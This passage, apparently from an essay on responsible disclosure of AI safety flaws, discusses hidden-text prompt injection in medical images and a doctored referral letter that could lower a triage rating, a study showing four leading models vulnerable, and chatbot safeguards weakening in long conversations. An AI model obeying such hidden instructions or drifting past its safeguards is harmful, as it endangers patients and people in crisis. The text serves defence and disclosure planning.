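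The pilot was still running in May, when the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records. With those records, the system could check the dose a patient claims to take against the dose a doctor prescribed. But it would also have more documents to read, any of which might contain hidden instructions.

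In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025), Clusmann and colleagues tested an attack almost the same as the white text in the referral letter. They put instructions in medical images, in text that a person would be unlikely to notice, and tried 594 attacks on four leading models of the time, including GPT-4o. All four were vulnerable, and some of the hidden text made them give harmful answers about the images. Since the attack worked on models from several companies, no single vendor's patch could have ended the risk, and publishing the general method warned hospitals that were considering such models.

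### Children and people in distress

Chatbots can also harm people who never asked for medical advice. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI acknowledged the same day that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls about a month later.

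A researcher who had found that weakness in the spring would have had little reason to wait 90 days before publishing. It was a behavioural flaw, which Transluce would judge case by case, and people in distress were having long conversations every day. A short public warning that the safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on would have helped parents and therapists immediately.

When a chatbot refuses to discuss methods of self-harm, the person most likely to use a published bypass may be someone in crisis, who would also be the one harmed. The researcher should share the exact prompts only with the developer, even after a fix, because they may still work on other chatbots.

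In August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Meta therefore changed its rules before the story appeared, knowing it was coming. A researcher can create the same pressure with a deadline of a few days, which is long enough to change a written rule but probably not to retrain a model.

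These users are harder to reach than heart patients. A cardiology clinic has a list of everyone with a certain implant, but a chatbot company may not know which of its users are children or are thinking of suicide. A public notice reaches some parents, and the company can put a message in the chatbot. Suddenly cutting off someone who relies on a chatbot for company could make their distress worse, so the researcher should ask a mental health specialist how to word the workaround advice and include a way to reach human help.

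### Questions to settle before publishing

The researcher who found the doctored letter can ask the same questions that these cases raised.

| Question | Answer for the triage assistant |
|---|---|
| What is the worst injury the flaw could cause? | A patient with a heart attack waits too long because hidden text lowered the rating |
| Is there a workaround that is safe in itself? | Hospitals can disable uploads and keep the rest of the assistant running |
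| Who can reach the people affected? | The vendor can reach the hospitals, and the hospitals can reach their patients |
| Which clinician or regulator should the researcher consult? | An emergency doctor, the FDA if the assistant counts as a medical device, and CISA if the vendor doesn't reply |
| What does the researcher gain from publishing? | Perhaps a conference talk, a bounty or new customers |

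The emergency doctor should see the advice first, because the doctor may know of harms that a security researcher would miss. For example, some patients may use uploads to send photographs of wounds or lists of their medicines. If the notice recommends disabling uploads, it should also say that the hospital will need another way to receive them.

If nobody can name a safe workaround, a public warning mostly spreads fear, and the researcher has a stronger reason to wait for the patch. If the vendor won't pass on a warning, the researcher can ask the regulator to do it before going to the press. A regulator can also take too long, so the researcher should give it a deadline too.

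Their own interest is the hardest of these for researchers to judge. A financial motive can distort the timing and tone of a disclosure even when the finding is true. Muddy Waters predicted that St. Jude could lose half its revenue, while the FDA told patients to keep using the company's devices. Nobody should hold an investment that pays more if patients are frightened. A researcher with something to gain should say so in the first line of the notice and let a coordinator with no stake choose the publication date.
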